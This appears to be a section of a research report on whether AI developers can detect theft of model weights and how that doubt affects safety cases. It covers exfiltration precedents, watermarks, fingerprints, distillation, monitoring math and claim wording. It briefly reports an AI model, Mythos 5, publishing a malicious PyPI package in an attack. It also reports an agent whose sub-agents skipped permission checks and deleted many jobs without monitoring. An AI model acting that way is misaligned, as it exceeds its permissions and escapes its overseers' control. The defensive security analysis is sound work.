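A developer could object that most of these cases involve documents, which are easier to steal unnoticed than model weights. Documents are small and scattered across a company, and hundreds of people open them every day. A frontier model's weights take up perhaps two terabytes, the company can keep them in a few places, and almost nobody needs to copy them. A thief would have to get a very large file past people who are watching specifically for its theft.

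Ding's method would not have worked on weights. At one megabyte per PDF, he would have needed two million PDFs to carry a two-terabyte file. Even with the file compressed sixteenfold, he would have had to upload about 360 PDFs a day for the whole period. Hanssen, who left packages of papers and disks under a footbridge, would have had similar trouble in the 1980s, though today the file would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

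One detail of the Mythos 5 incident also supports the objection. To carry out its attack, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Every package has to pass through PyPI, which checks it. A developer that sends all traffic from its weight servers through a few monitored connections is in a similar position, and could hope to notice a theft much sooner than an ordinary company.

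The best test of the objection is a theft of a large amount of data. In spring 2016, a CIA employee stole the agency's hacking tools, some of which WikiLeaks later published as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A thief might compress a two-terabyte model to 125 gigabytes, which is less than the lower figure. The upper figure is equivalent to 17 uncompressed copies of the model.

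The CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017, about a year after it happened. According to passages of the report that TechTarget quotes, the stolen data were on a system with no monitoring of what users did and no strong audit of the server. Even after an investigation, the agency could not establish how much data had been taken, and its highest estimate was almost 190 times its lowest.

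The CIA also concluded that if the thief had been working for a foreign state that kept the tools to itself, "we might still be unaware of the loss" (quoted in Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*). It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on its mission systems.

The Vault 7 data were large and extremely valuable, but nobody was watching them, and their size alone raised no alarm. CISA's testers also moved mock data out of a network without any reaction. A large file is easier to notice only if someone measures what leaves the network and looks at the result.

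A log of who opened the weights file would also not record a copy made from beneath the operating system. Mandiant reports that skilled attackers now target the layer of software there that manages virtual machines and their storage, from which they can clone a server's entire disk without logging in to the server. The copy would still have to leave the building, so a limit on outgoing data is better evidence than a record of access. But BRICKSTORM runs on the network equipment that this data would pass through, so a developer that takes its measurements from that equipment also has to show that the equipment has not been compromised.

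Weights are probably easier to guard than documents if the developer limits the number of copies and the routes out, and keeps independent records of those routes for years. A developer that did this could fairly argue that the Ding and Hanssen cases are weak evidence about its own chance of missing a theft.

That argument covers only the period since the measures began. The CIA's experience is a closer comparison for weights that a developer stored before it had such controls.

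## Signs of theft that appear after the weights have gone

The CIA learned that it had lost its hacking tools when WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained them. Someone who steals a model's weights might also reveal the theft by what they do next.

| Sign | What someone would notice | How a careful thief avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Public leak | The file on a download site | Keeps the file private |
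| Rival service | A model that behaves like the stolen one | Uses the model only internally |
| Sale offer | An advertisement on a criminal forum | Sells to one known buyer, or not at all |
| Intelligence warning | An agency finds the copy or overhears people discussing it | Tells few people and runs the model on isolated machines |
| Defector | A member of the thief's organisation talks | Can only limit how many people know |

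Which of these signs appear depends mostly on what the thief wants. An activist will publish the weights, while a state that wants the model for itself will try to prevent all five signs.

### Two models that leaked in public

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files were easy to recognise because they carried the model's name and anyone could run them. Researchers with an approved copy could also compare checksums, short numbers computed from a file that change if the file does. Many people already had the files by the time Meta asked websites to remove them.

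The second leak was harder to identify. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face without naming its maker. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium. The French company Mistral offered that model only through its own service, so they had no official copy to compare with the file. Some suspected a leak, while others thought someone had trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on Mistral's answers. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further.

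Both leaks were discovered within days, but only because the leakers published the files. If foreign agencies had secretly copied other models in the same years, the public record would look the same.

The absence of a public copy is more useful in a safety case limited to novices, because people would probably recognise a leading model soon after it appeared on a popular download site but would be much less likely to notice a private sale.

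### What has surfaced since

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several incidents could be mistaken for such a theft.

In September 2026, someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. Amir (2026) points out in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked a lot like material leaked in May. The offer was for code, not weights, but someone claiming to sell weights could just as easily be reselling old files or lying about having any.

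A developer can check an offer to sell its weights if it can get a sample. Weights stored in two bytes each can take thousands of different values, so a run of 100 consecutive weights would almost never match the developer's file by accident. The developer needs to have kept every version of the model, because the sample might come from an old one. If the seller has fine-tuned or compressed the weights, the developer has to look for a close resemblance instead of an exact match.

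News reports also use "theft" for different things. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers two events, neither a theft of weights. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, and it separately released 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool by accident. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) is about researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI who reached OpenAI's private code during a security test.

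Evidence of unauthorised access can depend heavily on one person talking, as it did when a group used Mythos Preview without permission in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter. According to Fortune (2026), the group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported on it. The group had used information about Anthropic's practices, which other hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor, to guess where to find the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

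Companies can also describe a breach too vaguely for outsiders to know what was lost. In October 2026, criminals twice stole data from Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. The second time, they reached its development machines through a cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists the losses as billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights.

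A developer may also know of a theft and keep quiet, which makes the absence of news weaker evidence that none occurred. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

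### Marking each copy

If a stolen file does turn up, the developer will want to know which copy it came from. A *forensic watermark* is a hidden message in the weights that identifies the copy. Brown and colleagues, whose work on compression also covers defences, tested one that works as follows:

1. The developer writes a 128-bit message that gives the time and the place where the copy was made, such as a particular server. It adds check bits, which make it possible to repair errors later.
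2. A secret key selects some of the weights in a layer and assigns each a plus or a minus.
3. To store a 1, the developer moves each selected weight slightly in the direction of its sign. To store a 0, it moves each one the other way.
4. To read the bit from a suspect file, the developer multiplies the selected weights by their signs and adds them up. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0.

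The size of each change is

$$\gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where *σ* is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the layer and *R* is the number of selected weights. If *R* is 10,000, each weight moves by only 6 per cent of the spread. Without a mark, the total in step 4 would typically be within about 100*σ* of zero. The mark moves it by 600*σ*, so a single bit is easy to read even though no individual weight looks unusual.

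Fine-tuning could corrupt the message, so Brown and colleagues used a batch of text to estimate the direction in which training would change the layer, and kept the mark out of that direction. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens at several training speeds. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits came out wrong, and the check bits corrected them all.

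This result is promising, but the test was undemanding. The researchers marked only one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. Elsewhere in the paper, to restore a compressed model, they trained it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark, and they report no result for a marked layer after their own compression.

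The 64 check bits can correct only about seven wrong bits, which leaves a narrow margin. At an error rate of 3 per cent, about six bits would be wrong in a 192-bit block, which is just long enough for the message and its check bits, and about 15 in a block of the code's full length. But the developer doesn't have to decode the message if it can compare the recovered bits with a list of the messages it issued. If 30 per cent of the 192 bits were wrong, about 134 would still match the right entry, while an unrelated file would match an entry on about 96, give or take seven. Even with a thousand entries on the list, an unrelated file would be very unlikely to match any of them on 134 bits.

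A thief can also rearrange a model's internal parts without changing its answers, which moves the marked weights to places where the developer won't look for them. Brown and colleagues studied a related defence in which the developer keeps transforming the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that a thief could undo much of this with little effort for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder. A developer would have an advantage in undoing a thief's rearrangement because it still has the original weights to compare with.

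Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as watermarked, but he did not explain what the mark was or whether it had identified the customer.

### Recognising a model without a mark

A developer that has the suspect weights can recognise its own model without a watermark. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text. But a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to the original's. This resemblance is called a *fingerprint*, and the developer can measure it without having embedded anything in the model.

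One way to compare two models is to line up a million weights from each and compute their correlation, which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If fine-tuning moved each weight by a random amount of about a tenth of the usual spread, the correlation would still be above 0.99. If a thief compressed the file sixteenfold by keeping only the sign of each weight, the correlation would be about 0.8 for weights that follow a bell curve, which is still an unmistakable match. The watermark in the example above would also survive this compression in theory, with its signal falling from six times the noise to about 4.8 times. Further training to repair the model would weaken both the correlation and the watermark, but someone would have to measure by how much.

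Comparing weights directly is harder if the thief changes the size or arrangement of the layers. Investigators can then compare summary statistics, but these are less reliable because models of similar design may share them. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the spread of certain weights in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro with those of Alibaba's Qwen. The group found a correlation of 0.927 and alleged copying, which Huawei denied. Anyone could download both models, but the comparison did not settle the dispute.

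If the suspect model is available only as a service, the developer can study its answers. The best clue is unusual knowledge that both models share. In 2024, a Chinese team showed that Llama3-V, a model released by Stanford students, could read ancient characters on bamboo strips. The team had trained its own model to do this using unpublished images that it had scanned and labelled itself. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as the team's model. Two of the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

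A developer can make a stolen model easier to identify by training it in advance to give arbitrary answers to secret questions. Suppose the developer plants 20 answers, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of guessing each one. If a suspect service gets ten right, chance is not a plausible explanation. A company that had only trained its own model to imitate the developer's would be unlikely to have picked up the answers, because it would never have asked the questions. However, the thief's fine-tuning might erase the planted answers, and filters on the thief's service might block them.

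All these methods require access to the suspect model. The developer needs the file to read a watermark or compare weights, and needs to reach the service to ask secret questions. A state that runs a stolen model on a closed network provides neither, and scanning every model on public download sites would not reveal its copy. Watermarks and fingerprints are therefore useful for investigating a suspected theft, but they are almost no evidence that no theft has happened.

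### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

A rival's model may resemble a developer's model because the rival trained it on that model's answers. In a joint advisory announced on 8 September 2026 (NSA, 2026), NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

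The companies are accused of querying the models and collecting their answers, not of copying files. They allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and grey-market go-betweens known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. They allegedly also extracted the models' written reasoning, which shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

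A commentary in China-US Focus describes how Moonshot's model could be tricked into referring to itself as its American rival, Claude. A model will do this without stolen weights if its training data contain enough answers in which Claude gives its name, so the behavior does not prove theft. The company that trained the model need not have queried Claude. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct querying.

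Because distillation is so common, a close resemblance between a rival's service and the developer's model is weak evidence of theft. In a hypothetical case, a rival has a 2 per cent chance of holding a stolen copy, and its service has a 90 per cent chance of showing a close resemblance if it does. If only 1 per cent of innocent rivals would show the same resemblance, seeing it would raise the chance of theft to about 65 per cent. If 30 per cent would, because many companies distil, the chance would rise to only about 6 per cent.

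The developer could learn more by checking the resemblance against its own records. If a rival's model shares unusual behaviors with a version that the developer never released, distillation through the public service can't explain them. The amount of suspicious traffic is less informative, because the routes that the agencies describe hide much of it. Just Security also points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given campaign improved a rival's model.

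Distillation can also hide a real theft. A thief could run the stolen weights in private, generate as many answers as it liked, and train a new model on them. The new model would contain neither the watermark nor the original weights, and the developer's logs would contain no unusual queries. The thief could then release the new model and, if accused, admit only to ordinary distillation.

### What an intelligence agency could add

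An intelligence agency can look in places that a developer can't. It might intercept messages about a stolen model, recruit someone who works with it, or find the weights on a server where hackers store stolen files. According to press reports in the Netherlands, Dutch intelligence officers got inside a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched the group attack the US State Department, and warned the Americans. Outsiders are the first to reveal about 40 per cent of the intrusions that the attackers don't announce.

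A defector can reveal a theft that no technical search would find, but perhaps not for decades, by which time the stolen model would probably be obsolete. Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union and stopped spying in about 1972. Twenty years later, the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin defected to Britain with notes that identified her.

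An agency that knows of a theft may have good reasons not to tell the developer. If only five people in a foreign ministry know about the stolen copy, a warning could expose the one who told the agency. The thief might be an employee who would hear about the warning and destroy evidence. The agency might also want to keep watching, or the developer might have nobody cleared to receive the details. Sometimes the agency won't realize that an encrypted two-terabyte file on a hacker's server contains model weights.

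Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second among all AI security priorities. The researchers also want governments to set up channels for sharing classified intelligence with AI companies. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memo that the administration would share intelligence about distillation campaigns, including the tactics used (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A commentary in Lawfare called the planned actions underwhelming. The promises that Security Management lists are all about distillation, so neither a developer nor its critics can infer from them that the government would report a theft of weights.

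Even the claims the government publishes are often hard to check. In July, Kratsios wrote "We have information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The September advisory named companies, models and methods, but it contains dates that can't be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models that year, so the agencies may have given the wrong period. If a safety case relied on a secret version of the same analysis, readers couldn't notice such a mistake.

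Silence from the government is only weak evidence that a developer's weights have not been stolen. Suppose an agency would learn of three thefts in ten and would tell the developer about half of those. The developer would then hear nothing after 85 per cent of thefts, so silence would lower an estimated 10 per cent chance of theft only to about 8.6 per cent. Even if the agency reported everything it learned, the estimate would fall only to about 7.2 per cent, because the agency would still miss most thefts.

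A developer could get more useful evidence from the government by asking for a dated statement about named models. The government agency would have to state whether its analysts had searched for signs of theft, because "we have no information" means little if nobody looked. It would also have to state which broad kinds of sources they had used and whether it would disclose a theft if it found one. An independent reviewer with the necessary clearance could read the secret evidence and publish a judgement of how likely the agency would have been to notice a theft by each class of adversary. The safety case could then cite that judgement and give a date by which the agency must renew its statement.

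A warning that a theft *has* happened should carry much more weight, even if the agency can't explain how it knows. The developer would have to stop assuming that no theft had happened while it investigated. A watermark could help if the agency could supply part of the stolen file. If investigators knew when and where the copy was made, they would know which server's logs to read first.

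## How confident the combined evidence can make a safety case

After audits, attack exercises, monitoring, output checks and contacts with intelligence agencies, the result is often that nobody has noticed a theft. How reassuring this is depends on two numbers. The *prior chance* of theft, π, is how likely a theft was before considering that nobody has noticed one. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that somebody would have noticed a theft by now if it had happened.

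### What silence is worth

If 1,000 developers each have a 10 per cent chance that someone has stolen a copy of their weights, about 100 of them have had a theft. If d, the chance of detecting a theft, is 90 per cent, about 90 of those developers find out and ten don't. Assuming there are no false alarms, the other 900 also see no sign of theft. Of the 910 developers with no sign of theft, ten, or 1.1 per cent, have had their weights stolen.

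In general, a share π(1 − d) of developers have an unnoticed theft, and a share 1 − πd hear nothing, so

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

If d is only 20 per cent, 980 developers hear nothing, and 80 of them (8.2 per cent) have had their weights stolen. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the original 10 per cent probability of theft by less than a fifth.

A developer should do this calculation separately for each class of adversary, because the same monitoring might catch nearly every criminal and miss most intelligence agencies. The figures below are assumptions, and they use the same prior for both groups so that only detection differs.

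| Possible thief | Prior chance | Detection probability | Chance of theft, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Leading states | 10% | 20% | 8.2% |

If thefts by states and criminals are independent, there is a 9.2 per cent chance that at least one of the two groups has a copy. Raising d for criminals from 90 to 99 per cent would lower this only to 8.3 per cent, while raising d for states from 20 to 50 per cent would lower it to 6.3 per cent.

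Nobody has a good way to measure the priors. A developer might argue for a low prior because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft from a leading company. If it then lowers its estimate again because it has heard of no theft itself, it should do so by less than the full amount, since much of the evidence is the same lack of reports. It would do better to base the prior on estimates of how many serious attempts each class of adversary could make and how often red teams of similar skill succeed.

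Aircraft engineers also draw confidence from a record without failures. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why testing alone can't make them confident enough. If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only about 50 per cent. If they already had good reason to be 95 per cent confident that it had no critical faults, they could expect roughly another 10,000 hours without a critical failure.

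A year without a known incident is weaker evidence of safety for AI developers than for aviation, because people notice when an aircraft crashes, but a developer may not notice a theft. If a developer would catch a state stealing its weights only one time in five, a year without a detected theft is weak evidence that no state stole them.

### Thefts too recent to have come to light

The detection probability also depends on how long ago the theft happened. Suppose discoveries follow the 122-day median that Kutscher reports for espionage, and that the chance of discovery is the same every day. A theft that happened *t* days ago is then still hidden with probability

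$$h(t) = 0.5^{\,t/122}$$

This formula covers only thefts that somebody eventually discovers. The last column of the table assumes that half of all thefts are never discovered.

| Age of the theft | Still hidden, if someone eventually finds every theft | Still hidden, if half never come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84% | 92% |
| 122 days | 50% | 75% |
| One year | 13% | 56% |
| Two years | 2% | 51% |

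A safety case signed today is weakest for the most recent months, because recent thefts have had less time to come to light. If a theft was equally likely on any day of the past year, the average chance that it would have been detected by now is 58 per cent if every theft eventually comes to light, and 29 per cent if half do. If the prior probability of theft was 10 per cent, detecting no theft lowers that probability to 4.5 per cent in the first case and 7.3 per cent in the second.

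Assuming a constant daily chance of discovery is probably too optimistic for old thefts. An intruder who has stayed hidden for a year is likely to be better at hiding than average, and a thief who has already left may leave no further traces. Deleting logs lowers the chance of discovery further. If a developer keeps logs for 90 days and nothing else could reveal the theft, discoveries stop on day 90, when 60 per cent of the thefts that longer records would have exposed are still hidden. The 122 days are also counted from the intruder's entry rather than from the theft, so they are only a rough guide to how long a theft stays hidden.

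### Monitors that fail together

A developer can raise d by adding monitors, but only if they don't all fail at once. Suppose one monitor watches the network and another watches access to the weights file, and each misses 20 per cent of thefts when it is working. If they fail independently, a thief gets past both 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose both send their records to the same server, and a fault there disables them 10 per cent of the time. The share of thefts that both miss becomes

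$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.04 = 0.136$$

or 13.6 per cent. With a 10 per cent prior, the chance of theft given silence rises from 0.4 to 1.5 per cent. A third monitor connected to the same server would lower the 13.6 per cent only to 10.7, and no number of extra monitors could bring it below 10. A second server would help more.

Anthropic has had faults of this kind. One setting turned off its biological filters for vendors' staff and also stopped it from recording what the filters would have flagged. The vendors' own checks were little help. The Next Web notes that many could not have stopped even what Anthropic's report calls "CB-1 threat actors".

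ai.rud.is describes another case from the August 2026 risk report. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the sub-agents. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. If it had quietly copied files instead, staff would have had much less reason to look.

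Developers need evidence that their monitors are independent of each other. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which engineers are 95 per cent confident from testing, and 90 per cent confident from automated analysis, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubts of 5 and 10 per cent multiply to 0.5 per cent, which leaves 99.5 per cent confidence. If the engineers are only 90 per cent sure that the methods are independent enough, their overall confidence falls to 89.5 per cent.

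That is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, because the calculation gives the evidence no weight if the methods are not independent. Engineers who could still rely on testing in that case would be about 99 per cent confident. A developer whose monitors share a server can't always fall back on one of them, because a server fault may disable both. A developer that doesn't know how its monitors' failures are related can cautiously assume that all of them together catch no more than the best one alone.

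### What a possible theft adds to the risk of misuse

The example safety case of Clymer and colleagues estimates the risk from an assistant whose safeguards are in place. Call this R₁, and let R₂ be the risk if someone has stolen the weights. The total is

$$R = P(\text{no theft}) \times R_1 + P(\text{theft}) \times R_2$$

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same kind of calculation for any safety argument. It adds the risk if the argument is right to the risk if it is wrong, with each weighted by its probability.

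If a theft would make the risk 100 times as high, a 1.1 per cent chance of theft roughly doubles the total risk, to 2.1 times R₁. An 8.2 per cent chance raises it to 9.1 times R₁, and about 90 per cent of that comes from the possibility of theft. At that level, if the developer halved R₁ with stronger filters and R₂ stayed the same, the total would fall by only 5 per cent.

The sum also gives a target for detection. If the red team's results put R₁ at half the acceptable threshold, T, and R₂ is 100 times R₁, the total stays below T only if the chance of theft is at most about 1 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, d has to be at least 91 per cent. The developer would need to catch the testers in all of 32 unannounced exercises to support that figure under the zero-success bound for penetration tests. The result would apply only to thieves like the testers.

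At least for misuse by novices, the developer in the example can estimate R₂ by starting from the risk the assistant would pose without safeguards, which it already calculates as a step towards R₁. It should adjust that figure upwards because a thief could fine-tune the model to be more dangerous, and downwards because only people who obtain the stolen copy can use it. The factor of 100 is an illustration, and it would be much smaller for a developer with weak safeguards, whose R₁ would already be high.

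### How much harm to assume when the thief is a state

R₂ should depend on who stole the model, because a criminal group might sell it to anyone who pays, while a state might never let it leave a closed network. In the table, the chance that a state has a copy stays at 8.2 per cent, and only the assumption about what happens next changes.

| What happens to the state's copy | R₂ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
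| Stays secret, and the state does no extra harm with it | R₁ | R₁ |
| Has a 5% chance of reaching novices | About 6 × R₁ | 1.4 × R₁ |
| Certain to reach novices | 100 × R₁ | 9.1 × R₁ |
| The state itself does far more harm with it | 1,000 × R₁ | 83 × R₁ |

If a state's copy has a 5 per cent chance of reaching novices, thefts by states add about 40 per cent to the risk. Thefts by criminals who would certainly spread the model add about 110 per cent, even though they are much less likely to have happened unnoticed. A developer whose safety case covers only novices might therefore reduce risk more by improving its defences against criminals than against states, unless its defences against criminals are already very good.

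The last row of the table covers harm that such a safety case leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. Gekker and colleagues warn that theft by a rival state could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage and make an AI race worse. Neither effect appears in a threshold that counts only deaths from novices' attacks.

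A developer could argue that a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from the model. Until the developer has tested this with experts at that level, it should give a range for R₂ and say which harms the range includes. It can't leave states out just because their R₂ is hard to estimate, since leaving them out treats the extra risk as zero.

### A doubt that nobody can settle

Most safety cases are arguments in words, so the calculations above have to fit into a structure of claims and defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a copy of the weights for sale on a criminal forum. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as network logging having been off throughout March.

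Undercutting defeaters lower d. If d falls to zero, the chance of theft returns to the prior (10 per cent in the examples) but goes no higher. A rebutting defeater can raise it to near certainty. The missing logs could be both kinds of defeater if an intruder may have switched them off.

Developers can deal with many defeaters by investigating them. Suppose staff find an unexplained transfer of 300 gigabytes and trace it to a scheduled backup. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views of what this should do. One is that the explanation only restores the developer's earlier confidence, and the other is that raising and resolving a doubt earns the developer some extra confidence. For theft, explaining one transfer mostly restores confidence, but a record of staff noticing and explaining every such transfer is evidence for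 a higher d.

A much harder defeater to deal with is that a leading state may have copied the weights in a way the developer could not have noticed. No search can rule this out, and there may never be evidence to confirm it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, to AI. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported if nobody can refute or confirm a defeater against it, and so does every claim that depends on it. A safety case that flatly asserts "nobody holds a copy" would therefore fail, however good the audits were.

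Bloomfield and Rushby ask for *indefeasible* confidence, which means that the developer has considered the doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none of those left would change the decision. A developer can accept a remaining doubt if it shows that the resulting risk is negligible. In the examples above, an unnoticed theft by criminals doubles the risk and one by a state multiplies it by 1 to 83, so the developer can't simply list theft among its minor doubts.

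Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case for cyber misuse, in which seven components all had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in that part, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. If there is an 8.2 per cent chance that a state has stolen the weights, confidence that they haven't been stolen is at most 91.8 per cent. A safety case that depends on this premise can't reach 95 per cent, even if every other component is certain. The developer has to change the claim, improve the evidence or accept less confidence.

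### Five ways to word the premise

Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. The premise that the weights have not been stolen has at least five weaker forms.

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to named adversaries | "No criminal group holds a copy." | Theft by anyone else |
| Dated | "Nobody held a copy on 1 June." | Theft after that date |
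| Conditional | "If nobody holds a copy, risk is below T." | Whether anybody does |
| With reopening events | "We withdraw this claim if the logs fail for a day." | Thefts that cause none of the listed events |
| Tolerable even after a theft | "Risk is below T even if somebody holds a copy." | Whether the estimate of R₂ is right |

If a developer names the adversaries its claim covers, it can match the claim to its evidence, such as red-team exercises that imitate criminal groups. This approach also suits Anthropic, which already excludes some attackers from its security claims and, according to ai.rud.is, says that no frontier developer is yet secure against them. But a reader can easily take "no criminal group holds a copy" to mean that the weights are safe. The developer should include the risk from excluded adversaries in its total risk estimate, not only mention them in a footnote.

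**Dating the claim** to an earlier day gives thefts time to come to light. If a developer states on 1 December that nobody held a copy on 1 June, any theft that would make this false is at least six months old. At the constant discovery rate, at most 35 per cent of the thefts that ever come to light would still be hidden. The claim doesn't cover the latest six months, so the developer needs other evidence for that period, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data.

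Putting a date on a claim also limits how far into the future it has to hold. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how regulators can approve a new type of aircraft once they have enough confidence for its first few months and first few machines, then extend the approval as flights accumulate. A developer could similarly renew its premise that the weights haven't been stolen every three months. But unlike regulators, who can ground an aircraft if the evidence worsens, a developer can't recall a stolen copy when its claim expires.

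**A conditional claim**, which assumes the weights haven't been stolen, is the easiest to defend because a theft doesn't make it false. It suits a technical paper about safeguards, whose writers may know nothing about the company's security, but it isn't enough for a decision to deploy, because the person deciding also needs to know how likely the assumption is to be true. In Assurance 2.0, such assumptions appear explicitly in the argument, and experts give them probabilities. Someone at the developer should do the same for the assumption that no theft has occurred.

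**Reopening events** say in advance what would make the developer reconsider. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the assumptions behind each judgement, so that reviewers can call for a new assessment when circumstances change. For the no-theft premise, useful events would include:

- a gap in the logs for any machine that holds weights;
- an intrusion at a partner that stores a copy;
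- the discovery of an old flaw that a thief could have used;
- a new AI model that makes the attacks in past exercises much easier;
- a warning from an intelligence agency.

Staff could notice most of these events even if they had missed the theft itself. A list that contained only "evidence that someone has copied the weights" would add little, since the developer would notice such evidence no more often than before. The contractors' access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, should reopen the claim even though nobody took any weights.

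The developer must also decide how to respond when an event occurs. In the cyber-misuse case that Barrett and colleagues studied, the developer has one day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to revise the safety case and one more day to take the model offline. Taking the model offline would achieve little after a suspected theft, so the plan should name the people to warn and the logs to preserve.

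**Arguing that the risk is tolerable even after a theft** removes the need for the premise. Shah and colleagues describe "societal readiness" measures that could support this argument, such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit it. These measures aim to keep bad actors from causing severe harm even if they have access to dangerous capabilities. This argument is the most robust of the five forms because it holds against every thief and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. It is also the hardest to support for a very capable model, since the developer controls few of the hospitals, laboratories and networks that would have to be ready.

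A developer can combine several of these forms. For example, it might write, "On the evidence available on 1 December, there was at most a 2 per cent chance that a criminal group held a copy on 1 September. This claim expires on 1 March, or earlier if any listed event occurs." It would account separately for the autumn months and for theft by states, using a range for R₂. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby also advise putting a probability inside the claim when the developer wants to establish that probability. Critics can then challenge the 2 per cent figure directly, and unresolved doubt about theft by states no longer makes the claim fail automatically.

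### Whether the numbers are false precision

Many safety case practitioners would distrust the calculations in this section. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who most often gained confidence through peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred these to numerical methods, whose results they doubted.

They have good reasons for caution. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence and found that all could give implausible results. In one of their examples, retold by Bloomfield and Rushby, a system's safety depends on engineers having identified all the hazards. When confidence that they had done so fell from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90 to 86 per cent.

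Averaging could obscure low confidence in the no-theft premise in the same way. If a safety case has 20 equally weighted claims, 19 of them at 95 per cent and the no-theft premise at 10 per cent, the average is still about 91 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a developer should check whether each claim is acceptable by itself before doing any calculation. That check would catch a premise at 10 per cent, but one at 92 per cent might pass, so the developer should also calculate what happens if the premise is false, as in the sum with R₁ and R₂.

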